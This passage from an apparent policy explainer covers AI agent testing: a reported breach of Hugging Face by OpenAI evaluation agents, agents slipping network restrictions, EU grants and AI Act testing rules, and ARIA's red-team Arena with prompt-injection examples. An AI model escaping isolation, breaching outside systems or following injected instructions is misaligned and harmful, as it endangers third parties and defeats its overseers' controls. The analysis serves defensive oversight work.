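Parnes points out that the practices tell operators to monitor the model, scaffold, computers and network, but not the accounts and access tokens that agents use in other companies' systems. He advises companies to keep their own logs of what agents do in their systems. The July breach supports this advice, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents a week before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

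### After the practices

Although the practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. If the 72 hours began when a company recognised an incident, the deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The delay came from not recognising earlier events as serious.

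In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting held in May, two months before the breach, with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants warned that agent failures could develop faster than people can respond. NIST now plans to revise its general guide to security incidents, possibly adding a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports two other concerns from the meeting. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the same agent behaves differently each time.

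### Realistic tests or safe ones

OpenAI had a good reason to test its models without their usual safeguards. With the filters on, the evaluation would have measured the filters as well as the models' abilities. A developer that underestimates a model may release it with weak safeguards, and the public bears the risk. The July run also revealed previously unknown flaws in widely used software and a form of cooperation among agents that smaller tests had not shown.

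The case for stricter isolation is that OpenAI could have learned most of this without involving Hugging Face. After the breach, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing connections from this research environment, required stronger separation between the agents' machines and removed the shared package service. These measures would probably have stopped the July attack. But they also make some tasks impossible, and in May a task with unreachable files led an agent to look for a way out. A developer that tightens isolation therefore also has to check that agents can still complete their tasks.

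Several barriers are safer than one only if they fail independently. If three barriers each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But if all three depend on the same service, one flaw in that service can defeat them all. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a shared service that had one. The company has since concluded that it needs overlapping controls that do not depend on each other.

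The argument for giving agents real access is that artificial environments leave things out, as the simulated version of Anthropic's shop did. A sealed copy of the internet would lack the exposed passwords and forgotten accounts that OpenAI's agents found. Security tests could still confine the risk to people who accept it by using systems whose owners have agreed to the test, or copies of those systems without customer data. Hugging Face, for example, could supply a copy of its servers with some exposed passwords planted nearby.

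Testers can also limit the number of agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands within about a day of restarting its evaluations. It could have begun with 100, read their messages, and continued with 1,000 only if it understood what the first group had done. This takes longer and could still miss behaviour that appears only in very large groups, but staff might notice a message board while it had a few dozen users.

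Pausing is the most cautious option, and OpenAI has used it repeatedly. *Path to Astra*, which it published in September, describes a two-week pause in August that affected part of the training of models meant for release. Later in September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The argument for pausing is strongest when a developer does not know why its controls failed, because it then has no basis for expecting them to work next time. But a pause can interrupt safety research, and competitors that continue may be less careful.

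The interruption in early July shows that a pause helps little if it ends too easily. OpenAI resumed two days after discovering the compromise, once it had repaired the known flaw, and agents were back on the internet a day later. It would be better to restart only after new agents have tried and failed to escape the repaired system and someone outside the company has checked the result. Wijk and colleagues could not make such a check in August because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the planned repairs.

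## The European Union's grants for AI agents: the 2026 call and the CoAgent project

Governments can pay for outside checks and well-isolated test sites that companies have little reason to fund. In January 2026, the European Commission offered €38 million for research on AI agents through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The money was part of a €307.3 million package for digital technologies, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026).

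### What applicants had to promise about testing

Ideal-ist, a network of national advisers on EU digital funding, publishes the call text on its page *Next-Generation AI Agents for Real-World Applications in the Apply AI sectors*. Apply AI is the EU's strategy for getting businesses and public services to use AI. Projects should contribute to "some" of two outcomes, so one is probably enough. The first is agents that plan, remember and reason better, which makes them more autonomous, robust and reliable. The second is groups of agents that coordinate without a central controller and achieve more than a single agent could.

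Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did no better than single agents on average, so the goal for groups is demanding. A project can show that it has reached the goal only by comparing its group with a single agent given the same tasks and computing budget.

The suggested research areas are self-planning and self-optimisation, long-term memory and lifelong learning, multi-agent frameworks, and reasoning that combines text with images or other data. Testing is not among them, although lifelong learning in particular makes agents harder to test.

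The Commission did include some wording on tests, but it left most of the decisions to applicants.

| Subject | Wording of the call | What applicants decide |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Every proposal is expected to include indicators, benchmarking and progress monitoring | Which benchmarks to use, how often to run each task and what counts as success |
| The agents themselves | Effective agents need "appropriate validation and monitoring techniques" | What is appropriate |
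| Outside testing | Results "may be validated" in the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities | Whether to use the facilities at all |
| Earlier research | Projects should reuse public results of earlier EU projects when possible | Which results to reuse |
| Publication | Projects should share "communicable results" on a public platform | Whether these include failures |

A project could satisfy this wording by promising to raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 70% on a benchmark of its choice and running each task once. The call does not require repeated runs, hijacking attempts or independent testers. The experts who scored the proposals may still have preferred those with better test plans.

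There is a good reason not to name a benchmark in a call for research that will take years. The original τ-bench tasks stopped distinguishing well between the best models within about two years, and some turned out to have wrong answers. But the Commission could still have required good testing practice, for example by asking every project to run each task several times, publish the score of an agent that does nothing, and keep some tasks secret from the developers.

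### Two grants from 83 proposals

The Commission received 83 proposals and ruled out four on formal grounds. Of the remaining proposals, 64 passed the quality threshold. Their applicants requested €1,170 million in total, about 31 times the budget. The Commission selected two proposals and put a third on a reserve list.

Every proposal that won a grant scored 15, the highest possible score. Eleven other proposals scored at least 14. Differences this small probably depend as much on the assessors as on the proposals, so some of the unsuccessful projects may have been just as good. The published results do not name the winners. Ideal-ist estimates that they will sign their grant agreements by 15 December 2026.

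The Commission had decided in advance to make two grants of €19 million each. At an information day, its staff told applicants that a proposal could focus on a single sector but would then have to be particularly ambitious to justify the money.

A grant of this size can easily pay for thorough testing. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that measuring consistency on nine benchmarks would have cost about $200,000, which is roughly 1% of €19 million. A team with €1 million would have to spend almost a fifth of its budget on the same runs. Large projects can also bring together companies whose agents have to cooperate, hire specialists to attack the agents, and keep a test site running for years.

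The case for smaller grants is that nobody knows which research will succeed. Suppose each of the two large projects has a 30% chance of producing a testing method that others adopt. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If the Commission had instead funded ten projects of €3.8 million, each would need only a 7% chance of success for about the same result (1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%). This calculation treats a small success as equal to a large one and assumes that the projects fail independently. The argument is more convincing for a new way of scoring agents, which a few researchers can develop, than for a test that involves a hospital, a city and a telephone network.

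Competing for a few large grants is also expensive for applicants. If each of the 83 proposals took €50,000 worth of work, together they cost more than €4 million, or about 11% of what the winners will receive.

A large project can pass money on to smaller teams. The Slovenian government's *Cluster 4 digital 2026*, a briefing on that year's calls, describes a scheme with three projects of about €15 million each. These projects must run multi-stage competitions for AI developers in aerospace, drug development or telecommunications, and fund the selected entrants. Organisers of a competition need common tasks and scoring, which other developers could later use as a test. The agent call does not require such competitions. The UK's Scaling Trust programme instead awarded smaller grants on a rolling basis.

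### CoAgent: agents spread across many computers

CoAgent, which received an earlier grant, is an example of the kind of project the EU funds. According to the University of Innsbruck's *Cognitive Computing Continuum for Large-Scale Distributed GenAI Agents*, it has 17 partners and four affiliated organisations from nine countries, including South Korea and New Zealand. The participants include five large industrial groups, small technology companies, universities, research institutes and a public body. They want agents to run across large data centres, supercomputers and small devices near the source of the data, such as a computer in a hospital or on a drone.

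The partners start from three problems. Agents use a lot of computing power, their cooperation tends to break down when they run on widely distributed machines, and people do not trust their uncertain results. The research has three parts, which the partners call pillars.

| Pillar | Planned research | What it could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Agent operation | Software that decides where models and agents run, based on what the operator wants to achieve | Energy use, and independence from any one cloud provider |
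| Agent connectivity | Cooperation and shared decisions among agents, with networks and tools available on demand | Resilience when a machine, connection or agent fails |
| Agent trustworthiness | Secure execution, continuous observation, risk governance and alignment between people and agents | Monitoring, and human control over what agents may do |

For example, a hospital might require an agent to answer within two seconds and keep patient data in the building. The operation software would then have to find a suitable model on a local machine, even if a distant data centre had a better one.

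According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the partners plan to produce 12 "enablers", components that developers and infrastructure companies can use to build such systems. Four pilots will test them in traffic and transport management, medical device maintenance, drone missions and telephone network operation. The partners also plan to extend the work to biomedical research and smart cities.

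The drone pilot project would be a good place to test resilience. Suppose a drone loses contact with the agent that directs it and a backup agent takes over. If the connection returns, both agents may send commands, and the drone could turn back in the middle of a delivery. A contract for this system could state that only one agent may command a drone at any time. Before trying this with a real drone, testers could cut and restore the connection at hundreds of moments in simulated flights and count how often the agents break the rule.

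The project's other main aim is independence from American companies. US cloud providers run more than two thirds of Europe's generative AI workloads. CoAgent's partners want to help reduce that share to less than one third, though a single research project can contribute only a little to that.

Independence can also make agents safer in some ways. A company that runs its own copy of a model decides when to change it, so it avoids the silent updates that Bhardwaj warns about. Its agents also keep working if a foreign supplier withdraws its service. But running agents in many places gives testers more combinations to cover, and a small model on a device may make mistakes that a large model in the cloud would not.

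The target also measures where the computing happens, not how well the agents behave, so Europe could reach it with agents that fail often. CoAgent's published objective includes a figure for cloud use but none for failures, unsafe actions or the time taken to detect them. The partners may have agreed on such figures with the Commission, and publishing them would let outsiders judge the pilots.

CORDIS lists CoAgent under the 2025 call HORIZON-CL4-2025-04, which had seven topics. CoAgent was most likely funded under the topic described in Ideal-ist's *Empowering AI/generative AI along the Cognitive Computing continuum*, which closely matches its title and aims. The Commission offered €30 million for that topic, to be split into four grants of €6 to 8 million, each less than half the size of the 2026 agent grants. Assessors scored the proposals in November 2025, so CoAgent is very unlikely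 to have begun before 2026, and its pilots probably won't start for some time.

The EU is also funding an overlapping project, ARGENTIC. According to CORDIS, it is developing a common architecture, a developer toolkit and small models for agents that run on clouds and local devices. Its aims are independence, trustworthiness and measurable energy savings. Two projects with similar aims could be useful if both ran the same tests, because the Commission could then compare their approaches.

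### Between the laboratory and real use

EU research funding uses technology readiness levels (TRLs), from 1 to 9, to describe how mature a technology is. The levels show at what maturity support for agents starts and stops.

| TRL | What it means | EU support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Researchers have formulated the concept | The 2026 agent call starts |
| 3 | An experiment shows that the concept can work | CoAgent's probable topic starts |
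| 4 | The technology works in a laboratory | |
| 5 | It works in a realistic environment | The 2026 agent call ends |
| 6 | Its developers have demonstrated it in a realistic environment | Testing and Experimentation Facilities start |
| 7 | A prototype works in real operation | CoAgent's probable topic ends at level 6 or 7 |
| 8 | The complete system has passed its tests | Testing and Experimentation Facilities end |
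| 9 | The system has proved itself in operation | |

At TRL 5, the travel system might book trips in a realistic copy of an airline's reservation system. The small trial with paying travellers comes later. A project that stops at TRL 5 will therefore not run into the problems that Anthropic found only after real customers began bargaining with its shopkeeper.

The scale also suits agents less well than it does a new battery. If a supplier replaces the model in a system at TRL 9, the operator has to repeat many of the earlier tests, but the system's official level may stay the same.

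The Testing and Experimentation Facilities, or TEFs, are meant to help developers with the later stages. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* describes them as large sites where companies can test AI software and robots under realistic conditions, with technical help. They accept technology at TRL 6 to 8, so a project that ends at TRL 5 as planned would first need more funding to reach TRL 6.

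There are four facilities, covering farming and food, health, manufacturing, and cities. The Commission and the member states share the cost of €40–60 million per facility, or over €220 million in total. CoAgent's work on transport and medical devices could fit into these facilities. None specialises in customer service, finance or office work, which many of today's agents do.

The facilities also began with other kinds of AI. The Commission plans to add generative AI to them with funding from 2025 to 2027 (European Commission, *The Digital Europe Programme*, 2025). Some of their work is already close to what agents do. TEF-Health (2026), the health facility, lists a pilot in which the company Health Force tried to show that AI could handle repetitive hospital administration without changing how staff work.

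### What the facilities have achieved so far

By the end of 2024, the four facilities had supported 311 users, only 53 of them small or medium-sized companies, according to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025). Public investment had reached €189.7 million, more than the target for 2027. That comes to about €610,000 per user, but the figure will fall as more companies use the same sites.

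The Commission had no systematic data on how these users benefited and no data on whether companies went on to use the AI they had tested, yet it marked this entry as on track. It relied heavily on an outside study by Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues (2026), in *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme*, which included more than 100 interviews and surveys of 1,756 people. The data are missing partly because the Commission's grants did not formally require recipients to track the people and companies they served.

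The evaluation gives one example instead of such data. Median Technologies, a French company with about 250 employees, uses AI to help doctors detect and treat cancer. A partner of TEF-Health reviewed the company's design documents, risk analysis and evaluation plan, and identified missing information, which helped the company move towards certification. Such a review can prevent expensive mistakes at the design stage, but it does not test a working system under realistic conditions.

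When the facilities opened, FIWARE, a foundation for open-source software, compared them to Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests cars. The comparison only partly fits. Euro NCAP publishes ratings that let buyers compare competing cars, and manufacturers lose sales if their cars do badly. The facilities help individual developers improve their own products, and the Commission's evaluation contains no such ratings. A buyer choosing between two hospital agents therefore learns little from knowing that both companies used a TEF.

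The target is another weakness. By 2030, the Commission wants 100 cases in which organisations decide to integrate AI into their products, processes or services. If a test reveals a dangerous fault in an agent and a hospital decides not to use it, the facility has done its job, but the case does not count towards the target. The Commission could also count serious faults found before release and products that developers withdrew or repaired.

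### A small budget for better tests

The 2025 call that funded CoAgent had a separate topic on methods for assessing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The topic's budget was €7 million, about 5% of the call's €132 million. Researchers submitted 28 proposals. Twenty passed the quality threshold and together asked for €75 million, and the Commission selected two.

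The difference between €7 million for assessing general-purpose AI and €38 million for developing agents overstates the imbalance, because agent projects also have to test their work. But those projects have a reason to choose tests on which their agents do well. Researchers whose only job is to develop better tests have more reason to look for weaknesses, and other developers can reuse their tests. Because 18 good proposals went unfunded, the Commission could have spent more on assessment without lowering its standards.

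### Testing under the AI Act

The law can require tests that a grant only encourages. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has three relevant provisions.

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops or tests an AI system under the supervision of a public authority. It may include what engineers call a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but the two are different. Companies that keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, so they can discuss problems more openly.

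Real-world testing lets a developer try a high-risk system outside the laboratory before selling it. The Act normally requires an approved plan, the informed consent of the people involved, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The last condition is difficult to meet for agents that handle personal data, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

Post-market monitoring requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse information about how these systems perform in use, a stage that the research grants do not cover.

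In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act and postponed several deadlines. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

| Provision | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| At least one regulatory sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, including monitoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
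| The same rules for AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments also widened access to real-world testing and sandboxes from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026). Companies can therefore use the wider testing rights 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. This order makes sense if developers use the time to find faults, but it is less reassuring if they release their systems before the monitoring duty applies.

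One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management. Without the others, a company can test its agent thoroughly and still be unsure whether the tests meet the law's requirements.

The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may also set up a sandbox for the whole EU. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that smaller companies would have priority. But this sandbox is limited to systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A small company that builds an AI travel agent on somebody else's model would probably have to use a national sandbox.

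Much of the AI Act will not directly affect the two new research projects. The Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. Many agents will also fall outside the high-risk rules after release. An agent that books holidays is unlikely to count as high-risk, though one that controls road traffic might. For research up to TRL 5, grant conditions may therefore influence testing more than the Act does.

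### Safer agents or simply more agents?

Public money can pay for tests that no single company would fund and give small developers access to expensive sites. It can also speed up the use of agents, as the EU intends. The European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)* says the EU created the facilities to bring trustworthy AI to market more quickly and increase its use.

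Better tests can make agents safer for each customer and still result in more people being harmed, if companies respond by using agents much more. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year and fail seriously in 1% of them, or 1,000 tasks. If publicly funded tests halve the failure rate but also lead companies to use agents for 300,000 tasks a year, the number of serious failures rises to 1,500.

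Whether this is a bad outcome depends on how companies handled the other 200,000 tasks before. If untested agents did them and failed 2% of the time, they caused 4,000 failures a year, and total annual failures have fallen from 5,000 to 1,500. If employees did them and almost never failed, the change made things worse. To find out whether its grants make deployment safer, the Commission would need failure rates for funded agents and for whatever they replace. It currently has neither for the users of its testing facilities.

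Grant conditions could supply some of this information. The Commission already sets strict conditions when a subject matters to it. In the 2026 agent call, its requirements on ownership and control were far stricter than those on testing. Every partner had to declare who owns and controls it. A partner controlled by a company from outside the eligible countries must leave the project unless it offers a guarantee that both the Commission and a national authority approve.

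Stricter rules could burden researchers and discourage good applicants. This is a serious concern for a small grant, where a few weeks of paperwork take up much of the budget. It is less serious for €19 million, especially as 62 other proposals of sufficient quality did not win a grant, so the Commission could have lost many applicants and still had plenty to choose from.

Enforcement is a more difficult problem. According to Ideal-ist, observers of the 2025 evaluation praised the process but suggested that assessors look more deeply at how projects would carry out their plans. If nobody checks whether projects meet a condition, they will mainly respond to it by writing reports. The Commission could reserve 5% of each grant, or €950,000, for outside testers whom the project does not choose. It could also require projects to report near-misses, as the US practices of October 2026 encourage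 developers to do, and to publish their failures along with their successes.

These conditions would bind only the organisations that accept the money, and many of the conditions would end with the project. But a published test or a well-documented failure remains useful to developers who received no grant. If the Commission paid more for high scores, projects would choose easy tests, so it would do better to pay for completed tests and published results, whether or not the agent passes.

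## The UK's Scaling Trust programme and its public testing arena

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money, is paying for a shared testing ground, whereas the EU's agent call let each project choose its own tests. The testing ground is part of Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million for AI agents that act for people who have no reason to trust each other. These agents find partners, negotiate with them and check that they keep their promises.

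ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme's thesis, begins with agreements that cost too much to make. A contract over two pence worth of air pollution would cost more to draft than it is worth, so a council either closes a street to vehicles or lets the residents breathe the fumes. If AI agents could negotiate almost for free, a delivery van's agent could pay the residents' agents a small fee for each trip. ARIA uses "contract" for any such arrangement between agents, including a security protocol, whereas the contracts in Paduraru and colleagues' framework are rules that a program checks.

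To represent someone well, an agent has to know what that person wants, be capable enough for the task, and coordinate with agents that have other aims. ARIA leaves the first two problems to industry and thinks it can make progress on coordination even with "stupid" or "misaligned" agents. That is plausible where ordinary code enforces the rules, as when a card service refuses a forbidden payment. Such enforcement helps less if an agent has misunderstood its user and negotiates for the wrong thing.

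### A loan application, from requirement to report

The thesis gives the example of a borrower who shows a lender her financial history and wants to be certain that the lender deletes it after the decision. At present she has to trust the lender to do so. ARIA divides an agent's work into four steps, which might go as follows for an £8,000 loan.

The agent first gathers requirements, turning a vague wish into an exact policy. The borrower says, "They can look at my bank statements, but I don't want them kept." She hasn't said whether the lender may keep a summary or how long it may hold the statements. After asking her two questions, her agent writes that the lender may read 12 months of statements, may keep only its decision and her average income, and must erase everything else within an hour.

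The lender's agent asks for 24 months and asks to keep the reason for any refusal, in case she complains. The agents settle on 24 months and one reason from a fixed list. Both terms go beyond what her policy allows, so her agent asks her before it accepts.

The third component, the security reasoner, turns the agreed policy into a protocol. Nobody can prove that someone who has read a file kept no copy, so the protocol has to prevent the lender from reading the statements at all. Her bank encrypts them so that only a program inside a secure chip can open them. Both agents check beforehand that this is the program they agreed on. The program then works out the decision, releases the permitted items and erases the rest.

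Finally, the chip signs a record of which program ran and what it released. Her agent checks the signature and tells her that the lender approved the loan, kept only the permitted items and never had access to the statements themselves. She can have other software check the same record.

The borrower now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the lender. ARIA acknowledges that secure hardware is practical today but offers weaker guarantees than cryptography. Cryptography could let the lender calculate with encrypted statements, but it is still too slow for many uses. The borrower also can't tell from the report whether the decision was fair.

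For this loan, the agent only has to choose and configure a known protocol. ARIA's more ambitious goals are for agents to design new protocols during a negotiation and, eventually, to discover new cryptographic methods.

### Three tracks and their budgets

ARIA has divided the programme into three tracks: the Arena, tools and fundamental research. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives the budget for building the Arena. The first call for the other two tracks closed in March 2026, and *ARIA Scaling Trust*, a notice for businesses in Northern Ireland, gives the grant sizes.

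| Track | What ARIA pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Design, construction and maintenance of the testing ground | About £10 million over up to three years |
| Arena | Prizes for the best teams | Several million pounds |
| Tools | Open-source agents and components | £200,000 to £2 million per project, for 3 to 12 months |
| Fundamental research | Research centres | £2 million to £3 million each |
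| Fundamental research | Exploratory projects | £100,000 to £300,000 each |

ARIA's three planned research centres and the Arena's construction will together cost between £16 million and £19 million. The smallest grants are less than a hundredth of the EU's €19 million awards, and individuals without an employer or company can apply. A good idea in this field may be out of date a year later, so frequent reviews are useful. ARIA now accepts applications for tools and research at any time and reviews them every quarter, according to its *Scaling Trust* funding page.

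The tools correspond to the four steps of the loan example, and most of the emphasis is on negotiation and the security reasoner. In *Scaling Trust* (2026), its answers to applicants, ARIA estimates that the technology is now at technology readiness level 3 to 5. It aims for level 7, two levels above the target of the EU's agent call.

In the same answers, ARIA states that Scaling Trust is "not an AI safety programme" and that proposals that focus too much on safety will be at a disadvantage. It refers those applicants to Safeguarded AI, another of its programmes. ARIA defines trust mainly as cryptographers do, so an agent may be trustworthy in this sense if it keeps a secret and proves what it did, even if it acted unwisely.

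### From attack tests to proofs

Attack tests, such as the US government's hijacking tests, can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. ARIA wants the research track to produce guarantees against every attack of a defined kind, including attacks nobody has thought of.

Cryptography already offers such guarantees. Suppose two clinics want to find out which patients they share without revealing the others. Scrambling every patient's phone number with a public function and comparing the results would not be enough, because there are only about a billion possible UK mobile numbers and either clinic could scramble them all to recover the other's list.

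In a safer protocol, clinics A and B each choose a secret number, a and b. A function H turns each phone number into an element of a large mathematical group, where powers are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

1. For each of its patients x, A sends H(x)ᵃ.
2. B raises each value to the power b and returns H(x)ᵃᵇ in the same order.
3. For each of its own patients y, B also sends H(y)ᵇ.
4. A raises these to the power a and looks for matches.

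The order of the powers makes no difference, so a shared patient produces the same value on both sides. The other values look random. Cryptographers can prove that anyone who could learn anything from them beyond the length of each list could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently. The proof assumes that this problem is hard and that both clinics follow the protocol. The protocol doesn't stop a clinic from adding the phone numbers of people it is merely curious about.

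If a language model decides when to run the protocol, the proof still applies to the exchanged values, but a hijacked model could paste the patient list into a message. Developers can prevent this by keeping the list in ordinary code and letting the model only start the protocol. They can then prove that the list never leaves the code in readable form, whatever the model writes. This proof treats the model as a possible opponent, so it doesn't depend on how the model works.

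A similar approach works for protocols that agents write themselves. If an agent supplies a formal proof with its protocol, a small program can check the proof and reject it if it is faulty, regardless of which model wrote it.

In a cybersecurity funding call for Safeguarded AI, ARIA (2026) describes this kind of result as proof that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification". But a specification can be incomplete. A lender's program could provably erase the borrower's statements and still leave her salary in an error log that the specification didn't cover. ARIA claims only that such proofs would leave attackers fewer openings and let defenders concentrate on the rest.

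No one can currently prove that a large language model will understand its user or withstand every attempt to persuade it. A major reason is that neither property has an exact definition. Cryptographers, by contrast, define secrecy with a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them in encrypted form and guesses which one it is. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

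ARIA wants similar games for hijacking, but it is hard to define when the attacker has won. An AI agent booking travel should take into account a notice on a hotel's page that the pool is closed, but should not follow an instruction there to pay a different account. Both are text from a stranger that can change what the agent does, so a definition has to separate legitimate influence from manipulation. Proof that no system can meet a proposed definition would also be useful, because developers could stop trying to meet it.

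### How the Arena will work

ARIA originally looked for one partner to build the Arena but chose three: Andon Labs, which also ran Anthropic's shop trial; BT6, a group of hackers who test AI systems; and Amodo Design, an engineering company. Applications closed on 14 April 2026, and ARIA planned to open the Arena in the third quarter, giving the builders five months at most. The launch has moved to early 2027, so there are no results yet. ARIA has released an initial specification and is asking for comments, so the rules in its thesis may still change.

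The Arena will have two kinds of test, benchmarks and challenges. A benchmark scores one agent, or one component of an agent, without live opponents, and anyone can download and run it. A challenge puts several agents in a live session, each with a task and a security policy, such as a list of facts it must not reveal.

Standard teams try to complete the task and keep to the policy. Attackers, called red teams, enter agents whose only goal is to make another agent break its policy. ARIA will enter a basic agent and a basic red team of its own. It plans to update the rankings continuously, record them every quarter, and award a quarterly prize for each challenge and a grand prize each season.

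Some of the proposed challenges have clear criteria for success. In one, an agent has to work out a user's complete security policy by asking as few questions as possible. In another, agents gain points for finding the data they have in common and lose points if any of them learns more than that. The best solution is a protocol like the one for the two clinics, but the agents have to discover it. Other challenges are open-ended, such as running a profitable business or mapping a disaster site with robots, some of which report false information. For the robot challenges, ARIA wants to offer both a simulation that anyone can use and a physical site.

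ARIA will report two main scores: utility, for completing tasks, and security, for respecting policies. It also plans to measure cost and how well an agent performs across different challenges.

Separate averages for task completion and policy compliance can hide how often an agent achieves both in the same session. An agent that completes its task in 80% of sessions and keeps to its policy in 80% may do both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of sessions. ARIA could also publish this joint figure, but it would still need a rule for choosing between a very useful agent that sometimes leaks data and a cautious one that often fails to reach an agreement.

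The organisers may run challenges several times to obtain statistically significant results, and they will probably need many runs. By the formula for regression tests, it takes about 1,500 sessions per agent to reliably distinguish an agent that keeps to its policy in 97% of sessions from one that does so in 95%. The top teams may differ by less than two percentage points, in which case the prize could depend on luck.

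### Can agents write a contract and keep it?

Before the main programme, ARIA funded 14 short projects, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* project list includes work at Imperial College London on automated tests of agent interactions, and work on a security challenge for industrial infrastructure. In another of these projects, Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa studied whether agents that do not trust each other can design and enforce a contract.

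Their subject is mechanism design, the part of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested parties produce a good result. Suppose two companies agree to exchange datasets. If both deliver, each gains £3,000. If only one delivers, it gets nothing and the other gains £5,000. If neither delivers, each gains £1,000 from using its own data. Each company does better by withholding its data, whatever the other does.

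A contract can change this by requiring each company to pay a £2,500 deposit, which it loses if it fails to deliver. Withholding data from an honest partner then earns £2,500 instead of £5,000, less than the £3,000 earned by delivering. If the partner also withholds, the company loses £1,500 by withholding and nothing by delivering. Any deposit above £2,000 makes delivery the better choice in both cases.

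In the project, two language-model agents negotiated an agreement, wrote it as a program and deployed it on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Such a program, called a smart contract, can hold the deposits and pay them out according to its rules, so neither side has to trust the other with them. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview with ARIA, Marro reports that the agents came up with useful contracts and could enforce them this way.

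This shows the whole process can work, but the interview gives no success rates and no comparison with agents that had only made promises. Marro says nobody can undermine the resulting enforcement, but that is true at most of a correctly written program. If an agent makes a mistake in the code, the blockchain will enforce the mistake just as strictly. The program must also be able to detect a breach. It can check that a file arrived and matches an agreed digital fingerprint, but not that the data in it are accurate.

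The project involved only two agents at a time, and Marro wants to extend it to 10, 100 or 1,000. A group of 1,000 agents would need 499,500 contracts if each pair had its own, so large groups would need common rules. Some agents might also form coalitions against the rest, which cannot happen with two.

### Would companies build an arena anyway?

In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford argues that some threats arise only when agents interact, so nobody can predict them by studying each agent separately. A company that wants to test for these threats needs other companies' agents, including hostile ones, but its competitors have little reason to supply them.

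The usual economic argument for public funding also applies. Suppose the Arena costs £10 million and would save each of 30 companies £1 million. Together they would save £30 million, but a company that built it alone would lose £9 million. ARIA expects teams to release their code and models after competing, where it is safe to do so, and plans to make results open by default after 60 days. It also promises computing credits and equipment so that smaller teams can take part.

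ARIA also claims that no AI company or other for-profit organisation could run such a neutral testing ground. Existing contests cast doubt on this. Amazon's *Adversarial Arena* connects teams of attackers and defenders in tournaments through a central program. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on AI agents, with money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute.

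These contests have narrower purposes, though. Amazon runs its tournaments to generate data, and Gray Swan's participants attacked agents directly instead of entering agents that negotiate with each other. The stronger argument for ARIA is that a public agency has less reason than a company to end a contest or keep its results private when they become embarrassing.

Gray Swan's experience supports paying people to attack AI agents. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) reports that attackers in Gray Swan's public contests beat all 50 agents tested and produced 60,000 policy violations, about one in every 25 chats. Zou helped found Gray Swan and so has an interest in promoting such contests, but his criticism of fixed benchmarks is consistent with the results of the government's hijacking tests. He also reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks worked on other models, so a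 prize for breaking one agent can help protect several.

### Playing for the score

Any prize gives teams a reason to improve their score in ways that don't help outside the competition. A team could train its agent to recognise the Arena's standard scenarios, or tune its defences to ARIA's red team.

ARIA's main way of discouraging memorisation is to vary the challenges. It can add or retire them every quarter, wants to include games with rules the agents have never seen, and intends to design challenges that reward general abilities. Live opponents also help, because a memorised answer is of little use against an attacker who changes tactics.

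But live opponents also make scores harder to interpret. An agent's security score may rise because the agent has improved or because the best attackers have left. ARIA can use its basic red team as a fixed reference if it keeps an unchanged version. A red team might also save its best attack for the grand prize, which would make agents look safer than they are for most of the season. The quarterly prizes partly counteract this if they are large enough.

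Agents may also attack the competition itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no prize money to win. The Arena will bring together agents from many teams, some built to attack. Its organisers therefore need strong isolation and a scoring system that relies on its own records, not on what the agents report. ARIA plans to keep a register of incidents and set up an oversight board, with members from universities, industry and civil society, to rule on changes to the challenges.

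### From the contest to everyday use

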